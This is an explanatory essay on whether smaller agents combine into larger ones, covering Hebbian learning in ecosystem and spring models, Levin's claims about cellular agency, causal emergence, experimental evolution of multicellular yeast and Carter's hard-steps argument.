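Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, apply the same mathematics to competing species. Population densities take the place of the units' states, and the weights are the strengths of competition between species. Suppose a mutation makes an animal of species *i* suffer less from competition with species *j*, for instance because it feeds at a different hour. Such mutations arise more often if species *i* has more members, and they are worth more if species *j* is common. In the simplest case, the rate at which they accumulate is therefore

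*v*ᵢⱼ = constant × *x*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two densities. This is again Hebb's rule, and it requires selection only among individuals.

The model also has to assume that each species faces a fixed total amount of competition, so an animal that avoids one competitor runs into others more. Without such trade-offs, every species would become less sensitive to all its competitors, and no species would come to depend on particular companions. Power and colleagues call the extent of these trade-offs in nature an empirical question that is central to whether ecosystems behave collectively in this way.

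They simulated 400 species under two climates. Each climate raised the carrying capacity (the density that the environment can support without competitors) of some species by 1% and lowered that of the others by 1%. On a 20-by-20 grid, the favoured species formed a "hot" picture in one climate and a "cold" picture in the other. Before evolving, the community followed the climate. After evolving in alternating climates, it had two stable states that persisted in a neutral climate. The whole hot community reassembled from a few of its species, and it also recovered when the researchers randomised 80% of the pattern. A 55:45 mixture of the hot and cold communities moved to the one it resembled more.

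This goes beyond the memory of a bed of clay, where a new imprint overwrites or blends with the old one, but it did not last. The two states appeared at about generation 525, after which one gradually displaced the other. By about generation 575 the remaining one was degrading too. The model has no mechanism to stop learning once the memory is good enough, so the learned interactions kept growing while the effect of the climate stayed the same. Eventually the climate could no longer move the community from one state to the other.

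Power and colleagues propose a laboratory test with microbes. Researchers would keep a stable community at a new temperature for many generations, return it to the old temperature and check whether it has an additional stable composition. Swapping the evolved species into the original community one at a time would show whether the memory is in individual species or in the relations between them. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than the simulation, which shows only that the argument works under its own assumptions.

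### Where the sudoku claim comes from

In a comment, Liimatainen mentions ecosystem models trained to solve sudoku. The likely source is Power's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Distributed associative learning in ecological community networks*. According to its abstract, simulated communities learn to solve resource-allocation problems equivalent to difficult puzzles such as sudoku. Power represents puzzles, including the famously hard AI Escargot, as ecological scenarios and converts the densities of the species into an answer.

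"Trained" is misleading here, because nobody rewards the community for correct digits. A natural way to set up such a model would be to have one species for every possible digit in every cell, 729 in all. Two species would compete strongly if their digits together broke a rule, such as two 7s in one row. A solved puzzle is then a community whose members barely compete, and evolution between disturbances makes the community more likely to assemble into something close to that solution. The community learns only one puzzle this way, and there is no reason to expect the learning to help with the next.

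The abstract gives no success rate, and the thesis grades answers with a sudoku score, which suggests that an answer can be partly right. This evidence doesn't establish that simulated ecosystems solve sudoku reliably. Another experiment in the thesis supports the underlying mechanism. Communities had to resolve conflicts among their species, and evolution made them better at it only when they were disturbed. The disturbed communities also reached a higher total biomass.

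Hopfield's *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes a neural network that solves sudoku. Many puzzles can be written as satisfiability problems, which ask whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks designed to solve propositional satisfiability problems* (2023) gives a method for converting any such problem into the weights of a Hopfield network, then adds Hebbian learning and periodic resets. The thesis adds that selection on individuals can play the role of the learning rule.

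### Springs that learn without selection

The models described so far contain either a learning rule that someone chose, a payoff that units increase, or natural selection. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, dispense with all of these. They simulate masses on a flat surface, connected by springs that yield slightly. A spring under tension slowly grows longer, and one under compression slowly grows shorter. If *r* is the distance between two masses and *l* the natural length of the spring between them, the total energy is

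*V* = sum over springs of ½*k*(*r* − *l*)²

where *k* is the stiffness. The masses move quickly, which lowers *V* by changing *r*. The springs creep slowly, which lowers *V* by changing *l*. The creep has the same effect as Hebb's rule, because it makes the current arrangement easier to return to.

In a small network of 15 masses, the researchers let the springs yield while the network was in one arbitrary resting position. The network then returned to that position from over 98% of random starting positions. This is the same simple kind of memory as in Liimatainen's hanging net of springs, and it doesn't solve a problem, because the position was no better than any other.

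Results improved when the researchers used 300 masses and repeatedly scattered them. To score an arrangement, they transferred it to a copy of the original springs, let it settle and measured the energy. In eight of ten runs, the lowest energy after learning was more than three standard deviations below the average before learning. Comparing a lowest value with an average favors the method, but in the run the paper illustrates, the trained network also reached lower energies than the untrained network had in the same number of attempts.

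Another version used stiff springs to represent the problem and weak, yielding ones for the learning, with similar results. The yielding springs eventually stopped exerting any force, so the final arrangement had to be stable under the original problem alone. A third version applied masses with two possible positions to MaxCut, the hard problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Eight of ten runs ended more than four standard deviations from the average for runs without learning. These comparisons are with a network that settles repeatedly without learning, so they do not show that springs can compete with a good search algorithm.

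Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection is not the only natural process that can produce adaptation without a designer. They define adaptation as solving problems better than a process that only moves downhill to the nearest low point, and improving with experience. By this definition, the springs adapt. Biologists who reserve the word for traits that help organisms survive and reproduce will not accept the example, but the measured improvement does not depend on the definition. The idea also appears in wider theories of cognition, and *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* presents this kind of adaptation as complementary to natural selection.

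Springs don't sense or choose anything, so this kind of learning can't depend on the parts being agents. That helps the network view, because the learning could occur in more systems than Liimatainen's claim requires, but it also fits the rival view that capable systems consist of parts without goals. Buckley and colleagues do not claim that the right conditions are common in nature.

### Conditions that the models depend on

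Symmetric weights matter most. Two scientists who reviewed the ecosystem paper, Ricard Solé and Rob Knight, both objected to assuming them. Solé called symmetry the exception in nature, and Knight gave the example of a microbe that poisons another species that can't retaliate. Asymmetric weights can make a network cycle forever. In a network of two units, suppose the first copies the second while the second does the opposite of the first. Starting from (+,+), the units take turns flipping, beginning with the second, and return to (+,+) after four flips. No energy function can describe this cycle, because the energy would have to fall with every flip and yet return to its starting value.

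In reply, Power and colleagues point out that their derivation of Hebb's rule doesn't assume symmetry, and that learning changes both directions of a link equally, so interactions should become more symmetric over time. This reply is reasonable for many networks, but it doesn't work for the two-unit case. If every stage of the cycle lasts equally long, the two units agree half the time and disagree the other half, so the changes cancel and the cycle continues. It is an open question how often real food webs, with their predators and prey, would settle enough to learn.

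Learning also depends on the timing of weight changes and disturbances. If the weights change too fast, the network locks into the first attractor it reaches. The same thing happens slowly if nothing disturbs the network. If disturbances come too often, it never settles. Watson and colleagues randomise every unit in every round, a far greater disturbance than most ecosystems or societies go through and survive. They argue that smaller disturbances would still allow some learning, and that a species living in several places might experience different attractors in parallel. The experiments with full resets are not evidence for either suggestion.

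The kind of problem also limits what Hebbian learning can do. It records which pairs of units tend to agree, so it can generalise only if good solutions have such pairs in common. Suppose the product of three units' states must be +1. Four combinations satisfy this rule: (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Any two units agree in two of these and disagree in the other two, so a network that visited all four equally often would learn nothing, even though the rule is very simple. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their success depends on the problem and the learner both consisting of pairwise links. They expect harder problems to require deeper models, just as neural networks with many layers can represent more than those with one.

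All these networks are also small, with 100 to 400 units in the main experiments. The number of possible states doubles with each added unit, so success at this size doesn't guarantee success with the thousands of species in a forest or the trillions of cells in a body.

### From solving problems to responding as a unit

Even where the mechanism works, a network that finds better solutions need not have a goal. Any system of symmetric springs has an energy function, and a ball rolling downhill also lowers its potential energy. Pursuing a goal would mean adjusting to changed circumstances, but in one experiment learning made the ecosystem model less responsive to its surroundings. After 800 rounds of evolution in the hot climate, the community returned to its hot-climate composition even when the climate was cold. This looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal, though it may be useful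 if the cold spell is short.

*An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, by Tazzio Tissot, Michael Levin, Christopher Buckley and Richard Watson, comes closer to modelling a collective agent. Each agent in its model need only be able to take one of two actions to reduce its own stress. Once feedback aligns the agents' timing, groups of them start to respond the way individual agents do.

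The network of modules described earlier shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose one module of five units is at − while the rest of the network is at +. Each of its units has a payoff of 4 − 0.95 = 3.05. A unit that flipped alone would drop to −3.05, so none does, and the module stays out of line with the rest of the network. If all five flipped at once, they would still match one another and would also match the rest of the network, so each payoff would rise to 4.95. A module whose units flip together can therefore switch between two states in response to outside pressure, as a single unit does, without any unit needing a new ability or a representation of the whole.

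The paper sets a low standard for agency, about that of a thermostat. By that standard this is composition, because agents have formed a larger agent of the same kind. The model assumes this minimal agency in the units from the start, so it explains how agency might move up a level but not where it first comes from. The paper discusses a possible link with the synchronised cell cycles of developing embryos and with the origin of multicellular organisms. Experiments on living tissue are needed to test whether cells become a larger agent in this way.

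## Do cells and gene networks act as agents that combine into larger ones?

Michael Levin thinks small agents form larger ones in living bodies, as his simulations with Tissot, Watson and others suggest. He sees agents at every level of a body, from gene networks through cells and tissues to the whole animal. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) describes each level as finding its way through its own "space" of problems. A cell that turns genes up and down until it can cope with a poison moves through a space of gene activity, while a group of cells that rebuilds a lost limb moves through a space of body shapes. Levin follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. By this definition, a system without neurons can be intelligent if it finds another route when the first is blocked.

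### How far a goal reaches

Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", which *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) defines as the region of space and time in which a state of affairs can prompt the agent to correct it. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few minutes, while a beaver maintains a dam across a stream for years. The light cone depends on how far an agent's goals reach, not how far its senses do, so an astronomer's doesn't include the galaxies she photographs. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) had already proposed defining an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue.

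Links between cells are supposed to enlarge the cone. Gap junctions, for example, are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. Suppose ten cells each keep some substance at 5 units, and one of them drops to 1. If the channels are closed, the other nine stay at 5 and do nothing. If the channels are open, the substance spreads until every cell has (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6 units. All ten cells then detect a shortage of 0.4 units and make more, but none can detect which cell had the original loss.

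Levin and Resnik claim that cells joined by gap junctions similarly share traces of past events, build up the same internal models and become one agent, such as an embryo. Levin (2023) calls the electrical links between cells "cognitive glue" in *Bioelectric networks*. But the ten cells only pursue their old goal over a larger area, and diffusion and ten simple feedback loops explain everything they do. Levin's theory requires joined cells to have goals that no single cell could have, such as a leg of the right length.

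*Minimal Developmental Computation* (2022) reports a simulation of pattern formation in which the controller inside one cell could come to influence a distant cell more than the cell it was in. The cells also formed modules whose members mainly influenced one another. The modellers had not built in the long-distance influence, but the result comes from a simulation, not from living tissue.

### Experiments on living animals

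Newts provide some of the oldest evidence from living tissue. In the 1940s, Gerhard Fankhauser showed that salamander larvae with abnormal numbers of chromosomes have cells of abnormal size but still develop a normal structure, because the number and shape of their cells change to compensate. Levin and Resnik add that newt cells can form a kidney tubule either by communicating with one another or by bending their internal skeletons. This fits James's definition well, since the cells form the same tube by different means.

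Planarian flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment, can also adapt to barium, which disrupts the potassium exchange their cells need. Worms placed in barium lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate it, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik stress that the worms had never encountered this problem before. They can hardly have evolved a response to barium in particular, though they may have evolved a general response to disturbed ion levels.

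Levin's best-known experiments changed the body plan of flatworms. His laboratory cut the worms and briefly disrupted the links between their cells, and some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these two-headed worms again in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although their genes had not changed. Levin and Resnik conclude that the tissue stores an electrical memory of what to build after an injury. At the least, the brief treatment lastingly changed the target shape for regrowth, since damage alone would not explain why the same unusual body grew back.

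Levin and Resnik also cite an animal that regrew a leg over a year and a half after a stimulus lasting only 24 hours. They argue that when so little information produces so much, the experimenter has found a level at which the tissue can solve the problem itself. But a simple trigger can also start a complex process in a machine that solves no problems, as a coin does in a jukebox. The newts are better evidence of problem-solving than the leg, because a jukebox couldn't play its song after someone changed the size of all its parts. Levin co-authored the barium, two-headed worm and leg experiments, so confirmation by laboratories with no stake in his theory would add more than further results from his own.

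### Guidance from a larger structure

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, offer a different explanation of how cells stay on course. They accept that goal-directed things return to their path after a disturbance and find it from different starting points, but they think the direction comes from a larger "field" around the thing. A dung beetle, for example, uses polarised light in the sky to walk in a straight line away from a dung pile. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer do this.

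Babcock and McShea argue that a cell in an embryo, like the beetle, is guided by something larger than itself. Chemical gradients extend over many cells and steer a stray cell back. The cell's genes help make these chemicals, but they contain no information about where the cell is or what the embryo needs there. The embryo as a whole can still be an agent, because it contains both the gradients and the cells they guide. On this account, a higher-level agent needs a structure large enough to guide its parts, but the parts need not have goals that add up.

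Levin and Resnik reply that a field is not enough, because its effect depends on how cells interpret it based on their past. Babcock and McShea partly agree, saying that no one can tell from a field's properties alone whether something that enters it will behave in a goal-directed way. Cells also produce the field that guides them, so the cells and the field influence each other. Field theory therefore counts most strongly against the idea that cells carry the body's plan inside them, which Levin doesn't hold either.

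*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, makes a similar point about slime moulds. A slime mould in a maze settles on short paths between food sources. The paper attributes this to the mould's growth together with the maze that people built for it, and says that the mould does not compute the solution in any representational sense. The mould's surroundings therefore account for part of what looks like its problem-solving.

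### Memory in gene networks

Gene networks are the smallest candidates for agency in Levin's account. Some combinations of active genes in a network are stable. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* (2024) treats each stage of a cell's development as a stored pattern with its own basin of attraction, much like a memory in a Hopfield network.

Associative conditioning is a more demanding kind of memory. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food and, once they had heard a signal with it often enough, at the signal alone. A circuit with a response gene R and a memory gene M can do something similar. A stressful chemical U switches R on directly, while a harmless chemical N does so only if M is already active. M switches on when N is present while R is active, and then keeps itself on, so that N alone can later switch on R.

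1. Before training, N alone has no effect, because M is off.
2. When U and N arrive together, U switches R on, and R and N then switch M on.
3. When both chemicals are gone, R switches off but M stays on.
4. N alone now switches R on.

Exposure to U alone would not have had this effect, so the circuit has recorded that the two chemicals occurred together. Unlike the networks that follow Hebb's rule, it learns without changing the strength of any connection, and its memory is the stable state it occupies.

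Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, looked for such effects in computer models of biological gene networks and of random ones. They applied temporary stimuli and defined memory as a lasting change in how the network responds. In the models, networks from a wide range of organisms had several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning. An earlier paper, *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013), also modeled associative learning in gene networks, with stress such as heat or a toxic chemical taking the place of the food in Pavlov's experiments.

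Biswas and colleagues suggest that a doctor might pair a powerful drug that has unwanted side effects with a harmless one, and later give only the harmless one. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) addresses the reverse problem of erasing what a network has learned. Both papers use models. Levin and Resnik go further, writing that it is possible to train molecular pathways inside cells. A direct test would be to pair the two drugs in a cell culture, let the response fade, and then apply the harmless drug alone, using cultures that had received the drugs separately as controls.

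Even a positive result could be described without treating cells or gene networks as agents. *E. coli* bacteria switch to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. One can call this a decision, but biologists usually explain it as the behavior of a system with two stable states. The circuit with M also has two stable states. It learns in the ordinary sense of the word, but nothing in it indicates that the network has a goal.

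### What causal emergence measures

Levin and Resnik also argue that some higher levels of organisation have causal effects that their parts do not. They rely on research into causal emergence, which *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* describes as finding stronger causal effects after grouping detailed states into coarser ones. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel introduced the first measure of causal emergence, based on effective information. Effective information measures how much a system's state reveals about its next state when an experimenter sets the first state at random.

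Take a network with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it stays at 4. If the experimenter sets all four equally often, all four are also equally likely to come next. Knowing that the setting was 1, 2 or 3 narrows four possibilities to three, which is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Knowing that it was 4 leaves one possibility, which is worth 2 bits. The average is

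(3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

If we treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state A and call the other one B, then A always leads to A and B to B. The choice of state gives a full bit of information about the next state if the experimenter sets A and B half the time each. The coarse description scores higher because it leaves out random movements that make no difference to anything else.

The gain depends partly on how the experimenter chooses the settings. If the experimenter chooses A half the time, states 1, 2 and 3 are used less often than before, and the detailed description also yields exactly 1 bit, so the advantage disappears. However, *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found instances of causal emergence in every measure of causation it assessed, and reports that this didn't depend on one particular way of choosing interventions. The effect was larger when the detailed level was noisier.

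Biological networks are noisy. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes an analysis of protein networks from more than 1,800 species, in which the coarser versions had less noise. This is a good reason to study cells and tissues at more than one scale, but it isn't evidence of agency, because grouping also benefits the four-state network, which has no goals.

### Competent cells and natural selection

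If cells do solve problems, that should change how evolution proceeds. Levin points out that biologists can watch a genome produce a body but generally can't work backwards from a desired body to the genes it would need. A related difficulty for natural selection is that a small genetic change can affect many parts of the body at once. A mutation might improve an animal's gut but also put one eye in the wrong place. If the cells only follow fixed steps, the animal gets the misplaced eye along with the better gut, but if they can move the eye back, selection can keep the improvement.

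Repair weakens selection on genes, because selection acts on the finished body, which can turn out well through either good genes or good repairs. Levin argues that this pushes evolution towards making the cells more competent, which he calls an "intelligence ratchet". The simulation by Hartl, Risi and Levin supports the general idea, since evolution took a different course when the cell-like units could correct problems. But the simulated effect depends on the correction, whether or not the units are called agents, and biologists already use the word "robustness" for development that reaches the same result from different starting points.

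### The dispute over biological agency

*Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) is the most direct attack on describing living things as agents. It objects mainly to the view that agency explains things that mechanisms and natural selection can't. A biologist can explain why a wound heals by describing the signals that start inflammation, cell division and tissue rebuilding, and adding that selection tuned them. Saying that the body pursues the goal of healing adds nothing that an experimenter could vary or measure, and it doesn't predict when healing will go wrong.

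Inferring goals from behaviour is also a problem, because whatever a cell does can be called its goal. If a stem cell turns into muscle, one can say that this was its goal, but if it dies, one can say the same of dying. DiFrisco and Gawne show that returning to a path after a disturbance isn't sufficient evidence of a goal either, since organisms reach death from every starting point without death being their goal. They also reject the argument that cells must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually in birds, but saying that their wingless ancestors flew to a lesser degree explains nothing. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks ascribing a hidden self-awareness to all life.

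Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that the criticism treats agency as a rival explanation when it is something to be explained. Melting is real although it consists of molecules breaking their bonds, and nobody calls it an alternative to chemistry. Natural selection gave foxes the tendency to chase hares, but knowing this doesn't let us predict which way a particular hare will turn. Ball wants a theory of how organisms set and rank their goals. His reply successfully defends the modest view, but he abandons the claim that agency lies beyond mechanism, which was the main target of the criticism.

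The objection about death is weaker than it looks, because Levin and Resnik insist that only interventions can reveal a goal, and a wounded animal spends energy on repairs that delay its death. The stem cell is a harder case, because a biologist could call muscle its goal only after blocking the usual route and finding that the cell still became muscle by another.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. Their test is whether a thing could maintain itself and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal environment. Many cells, most organisms and many insect colonies could, but genes, tissues and organs mostly could not, because they work only in a particular position within something larger. This fits poorly with Levin's picture of agents at every level, since tissues and organs lie between cells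 and animals. However, the test only identifies candidates for having goals, and it measures independence rather than problem-solving. A liver might adjust well to injury but still fail the test because it would die outside the body.

Bourrat and Barron accept that talk of goals can be useful shorthand even for things that fail the test, as in the textbook statement that the heart is for pumping blood. But they add that it can also mislead, as when biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

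The remaining question is whether "cognition" predicts anything that feedback control does not. Comparing gene networks with animals naturally suggests looking for conditioning in them, but once the circuit has been drawn, it is enough to predict the conditioning. Similarly, a model with two stable states could represent the two-headed worm's altered target. The vocabulary of cognition seems to help researchers think of experiments, but it has been less useful for predicting the results. Levin and Resnik accept that every such result will have a physical mechanism and that simple regulation may not need to be described in terms of agency. They defend their approach by the discoveries it leads to, but add that judging it this way will take decades.

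*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) holds that all living things are agents and that nothing else is. On this view, an organism has its own goals because it must keep rebuilding itself, while a machine has only the purposes that people give it. Levin and Resnik, by contrast, count even a thermostat as an agent. If the stricter view is right, showing that cells combine into larger agents would reveal little about combinations of computer programs.

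### Cancer as a test case

Cancer should show what happens when cells stop acting as part of a larger agent. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin treats the border of a self as changeable, and links between cells can widen or shrink it. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours would go back to pursuing the goals of a single cell, and the rest of the body would become part of its surroundings. On the usual account, mutations damage the genes that control growth, and the cells that divide fastest outgrow the others.

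Tumour cells divide when they shouldn't on both accounts, so only interventions can tell the two apart. If Levin is right, restoring the links could bring a cell back under control even if its mutations remain. Brook Chernet and Levin tested a similar idea in living frog embryos. They found that the voltage of distant cells affected whether cancer-causing genes produced tumours, and that gap junctions were involved in this long-range control. *Minimal Developmental Computation* also raises the possibility that a gene therapy might work better on a cancer cell's healthy neighbours than on the cell itself.

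Few biologists think a tumour depends only on the genes of its own cells, because they know that signals from the surrounding tissue restrain growth. These results count against that view, but DiFrisco and Gawne would account for them by adding the distant voltage to the mechanism. Many tumours also recruit blood vessels and shape the tissue around them, which fits poorly with the idea that cancer cells return to a solitary life.

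To support Levin's reading, an experiment would have to show that reconnected cells both stop dividing and resume correcting the tissue's shape, for example by helping to replace a piece that the experimenter removed. If they only stopped dividing, reconnection might just have suppressed their growth.

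## How easily has evolution built larger agents out of smaller ones?

Every animal descends from cells that lived alone. If agents combine easily, evolution should have joined smaller ones into larger ones many times, so counting how often this has happened is a rough test of the network view. In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events "major transitions", after which units that could once reproduce on their own can do so only as parts of something larger.

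Their list had eight entries, and critics found it too mixed, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The last entry, the change from primate societies to human societies with language, doesn't fit the definition, because people did not become parts of a larger reproducing body. Biologists now tend to reserve the term for events that create a new population of individuals out of old ones.

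### How often it has happened

Among larger agents built from smaller ones, simple multicellularity, in which cells live in clumps or threads with little specialisation, has the most independent origins. *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity* reports at least 25, some in bacteria, and *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* reports "dozens". For comparison, image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded from this that eyes are not at all improbable.

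Complex multicellularity, with large bodies and specialised tissues, is much rarer. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) lists five lineages that evolved it: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. So at most about a fifth of the lineages that evolved group living went on to evolve complex multicellularity. All five are eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus and are far more complex than bacteria.

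Colonies with workers that don't reproduce evolved separately in ants, termites, some bees and wasps, and naked mole-rats. The eukaryotic cell, by contrast, seems to have arisen only once, most likely when a bacterium came to live inside another kind of cell, an archaeon. The earliest possible traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old. Eukaryotic cells appeared at least 1.2 billion years later, between 2.5 and 1.03 billion years ago.

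These counts include only lineages that left living descendants or recognisable fossils, so they could miss many others. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that an early eukaryotic cell took in more than 1.03 billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar compartments from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If a lineage this small had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that its merger had happened. Other early mergers like the one that produced the eukaryotic cell may also have left no trace.

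The counts also need to be compared with the number of single-celled lineages, which is unknown but enormous. Twenty-five surviving origins in 3.7 billion years is about one every 150 million years across all those lineages, so by that measure composition is rare. The number of origins may also partly reflect a lack of alternatives, since physical limits on cell size may leave few other ways to build a large body.

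### Yeast in a test tube

In experiments, researchers can calculate how often evolution succeeds because they know how many populations they started with. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten identical populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week, they replaced the wait with ten seconds in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be transferred.

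The first clumps appeared after 14 to 28 transfers. Within 60 days, clumps had evolved in all ten populations, and in all five populations of a further experiment. They look like snowflakes, because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and form branches. Losing a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to cause this, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. With the daily settling, clumps were 34% fitter than single cells, but without it they seemed to be about 10% less fit.

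A cluster reproduces by shedding a branch, which has to grow before it can shed its own branches. When the researchers allowed only five minutes for settling, clusters evolved to reproduce at more than twice the previous size. No single cell has a cluster size, so selection was now changing a trait of the cluster.

A simple division of labour also evolved. A few cells, never more than 2%, died early and served as weak links where a branch could break off. In a small sample of branches containing dead cells, the cell at the break was dead 76% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Between the 14th and 60th transfers, the shed branches shrank from 40% to less than 20% of the parent's size, so a parent could produce more of them.

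Bozdag and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 600 daily rounds, about 3,000 generations, starting with yeast from which they had already deleted *ACE2*. In five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. Its radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a roughly 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the largest clusters were over a millimetre across. Clusters also became more than 10,000 times tougher, going from far weaker than gelatin to about as tough as wood, because their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled. A cluster could now hold together even after some bonds between its cells broke.

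All ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic. Oxygen was scarce in the tubes, and a smaller share of the cells can get it in a larger cluster. The same yeast under the same selection for size thus evolved very differently depending on one feature of its metabolism.

Bozdag and colleagues write of the "surprising ease" of such transitions. But the biologist Richard Grosberg had already argued that multicellularity should be relatively easy to evolve, according to Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*.

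### What the laboratory supplied

The experimenters created the advantage of clumping through daily settling, which *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses is not meant to copy any particular condition in nature. When other researchers repeated the experiment for *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, baker's yeast took until day 19 to form clusters, and it never formed them without the settling. The biologist Richard Lenski, quoted in National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again*, cautions that nobody claims multicellularity arose this way in nature.

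Natural conditions can also favour groups. Ratcliff and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small-mouthed predator caused single-celled algae to evolve clusters of eight cells, which are harder to swallow. Scarce food can have the same effect. *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* describes ten yeast populations that lived on very little table sugar. Yeast digests this sugar outside the cell, so neighbours can share the product. All ten populations evolved clumps without any settling, although the researchers used a strain with about 100 times the normal mutation rate to speed up evolution.

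Baker's yeast may have evolved multicellularity more easily because many other fungi are multicellular. But *Experimental evolution is not just for model organisms* (Burnetti and Ratcliff, 2022) discusses a study in which a single-celled relative of animals also evolved simple multicellularity. The first step seems to be easy for several kinds of cell, provided that their environment favors larger size.

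### What keeps a group together

Cells in a group still compete with one another, and a cell that enjoys the group's benefits but avoids the costs can leave more descendants than its neighbours. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that in another species of yeast, clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds of settling, but single-celled free-riders persisted alongside them.

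The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 when selection favours a costly sacrifice. If *c* is the number of offspring that an individual gives up, *b* the number that others gain and *r* their relatedness to it, a gene for the sacrifice spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Suppose a yeast cell that dies early gives up two offspring, and the weak link it creates lets the rest of the cluster produce three more. If the cluster is a clone, relatedness (*r*) is 1, and a gene for early death spreads because 1 × 3 is more than 2. If only half the beneficiaries belong to the same clone and the others are unrelated, *r* is about 0.5. The benefit then counts for only 1.5, so the gene disappears. With these numbers, the gene spreads only if *r* is above two-thirds.

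Snowflake yeast keeps *r* high without any special defence against cheats. All the cells on a branch descend from the cell at its base, so each new cluster that breaks off descends from a single cell, as an animal does from a fertilised egg. Because of this single-cell bottleneck, the descendants of a mutant cheat soon end up in clusters made up only of cheats, where there are no cooperators to exploit.

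Yeast cells can also form groups by sticking to whatever cells they meet. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares the two methods. Sticky yeast easily reached a visible size, while snowflake yeast needed 400 to 600 transfers to evolve the changes required to do so. But sticky groups can mix unrelated cells, and the paper reports a growing consensus that sustained complexity depends on clonal growth. Some organisms combine both methods. *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate* (Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals.

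The eukaryotic cell formed from two organisms on different branches of life, so kinship cannot explain their cooperation. Unrelated partners must benefit each other directly, and their interests must stay aligned after they merge. Mitochondria, the descendants of the captured bacterium, now reproduce only inside their hosts, so a mitochondrion that badly harms its host also hurts its own chances of reproducing.

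Most multicellular bodies began with near-identical cells that failed to separate, which is a very specific kind of connection. Unrelated organisms have merged into a single reproducing unit much less often. This makes it harder to argue that agents combine easily regardless of what connects them.

### Were the rare steps improbable or just late?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that some steps on the way to humans were extremely improbable. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the life of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligent observers typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If they typically took much less time, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that they typically take far longer than any star lasts, so most planets lose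 their star before observers evolve, and observers exist only on the few planets where the improbable steps happened unusually quickly.

Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard steps". His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that were "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance that one such step happens within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, so the chance that *n* of them happen in sequence is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. With five hard steps, halving the time reduces the chance to (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of what it was. So of the planets that complete all five steps, 31 in 32 do so in the second half of the available time, which would explain why humans arrived late.

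The model also predicts that the steps will be fairly evenly spaced. Mills and colleagues estimate that the Earth's habitable period will end about 5.6 billion years after the planet formed, so five equally hard steps should be about 5.6/6 = 0.93 billion years apart. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which is a good match. But people chose these candidates already knowing the history, and only life, the eukaryotic cell and multicellular animals are major transitions, so the match is weak evidence about how hard it is to form larger units.

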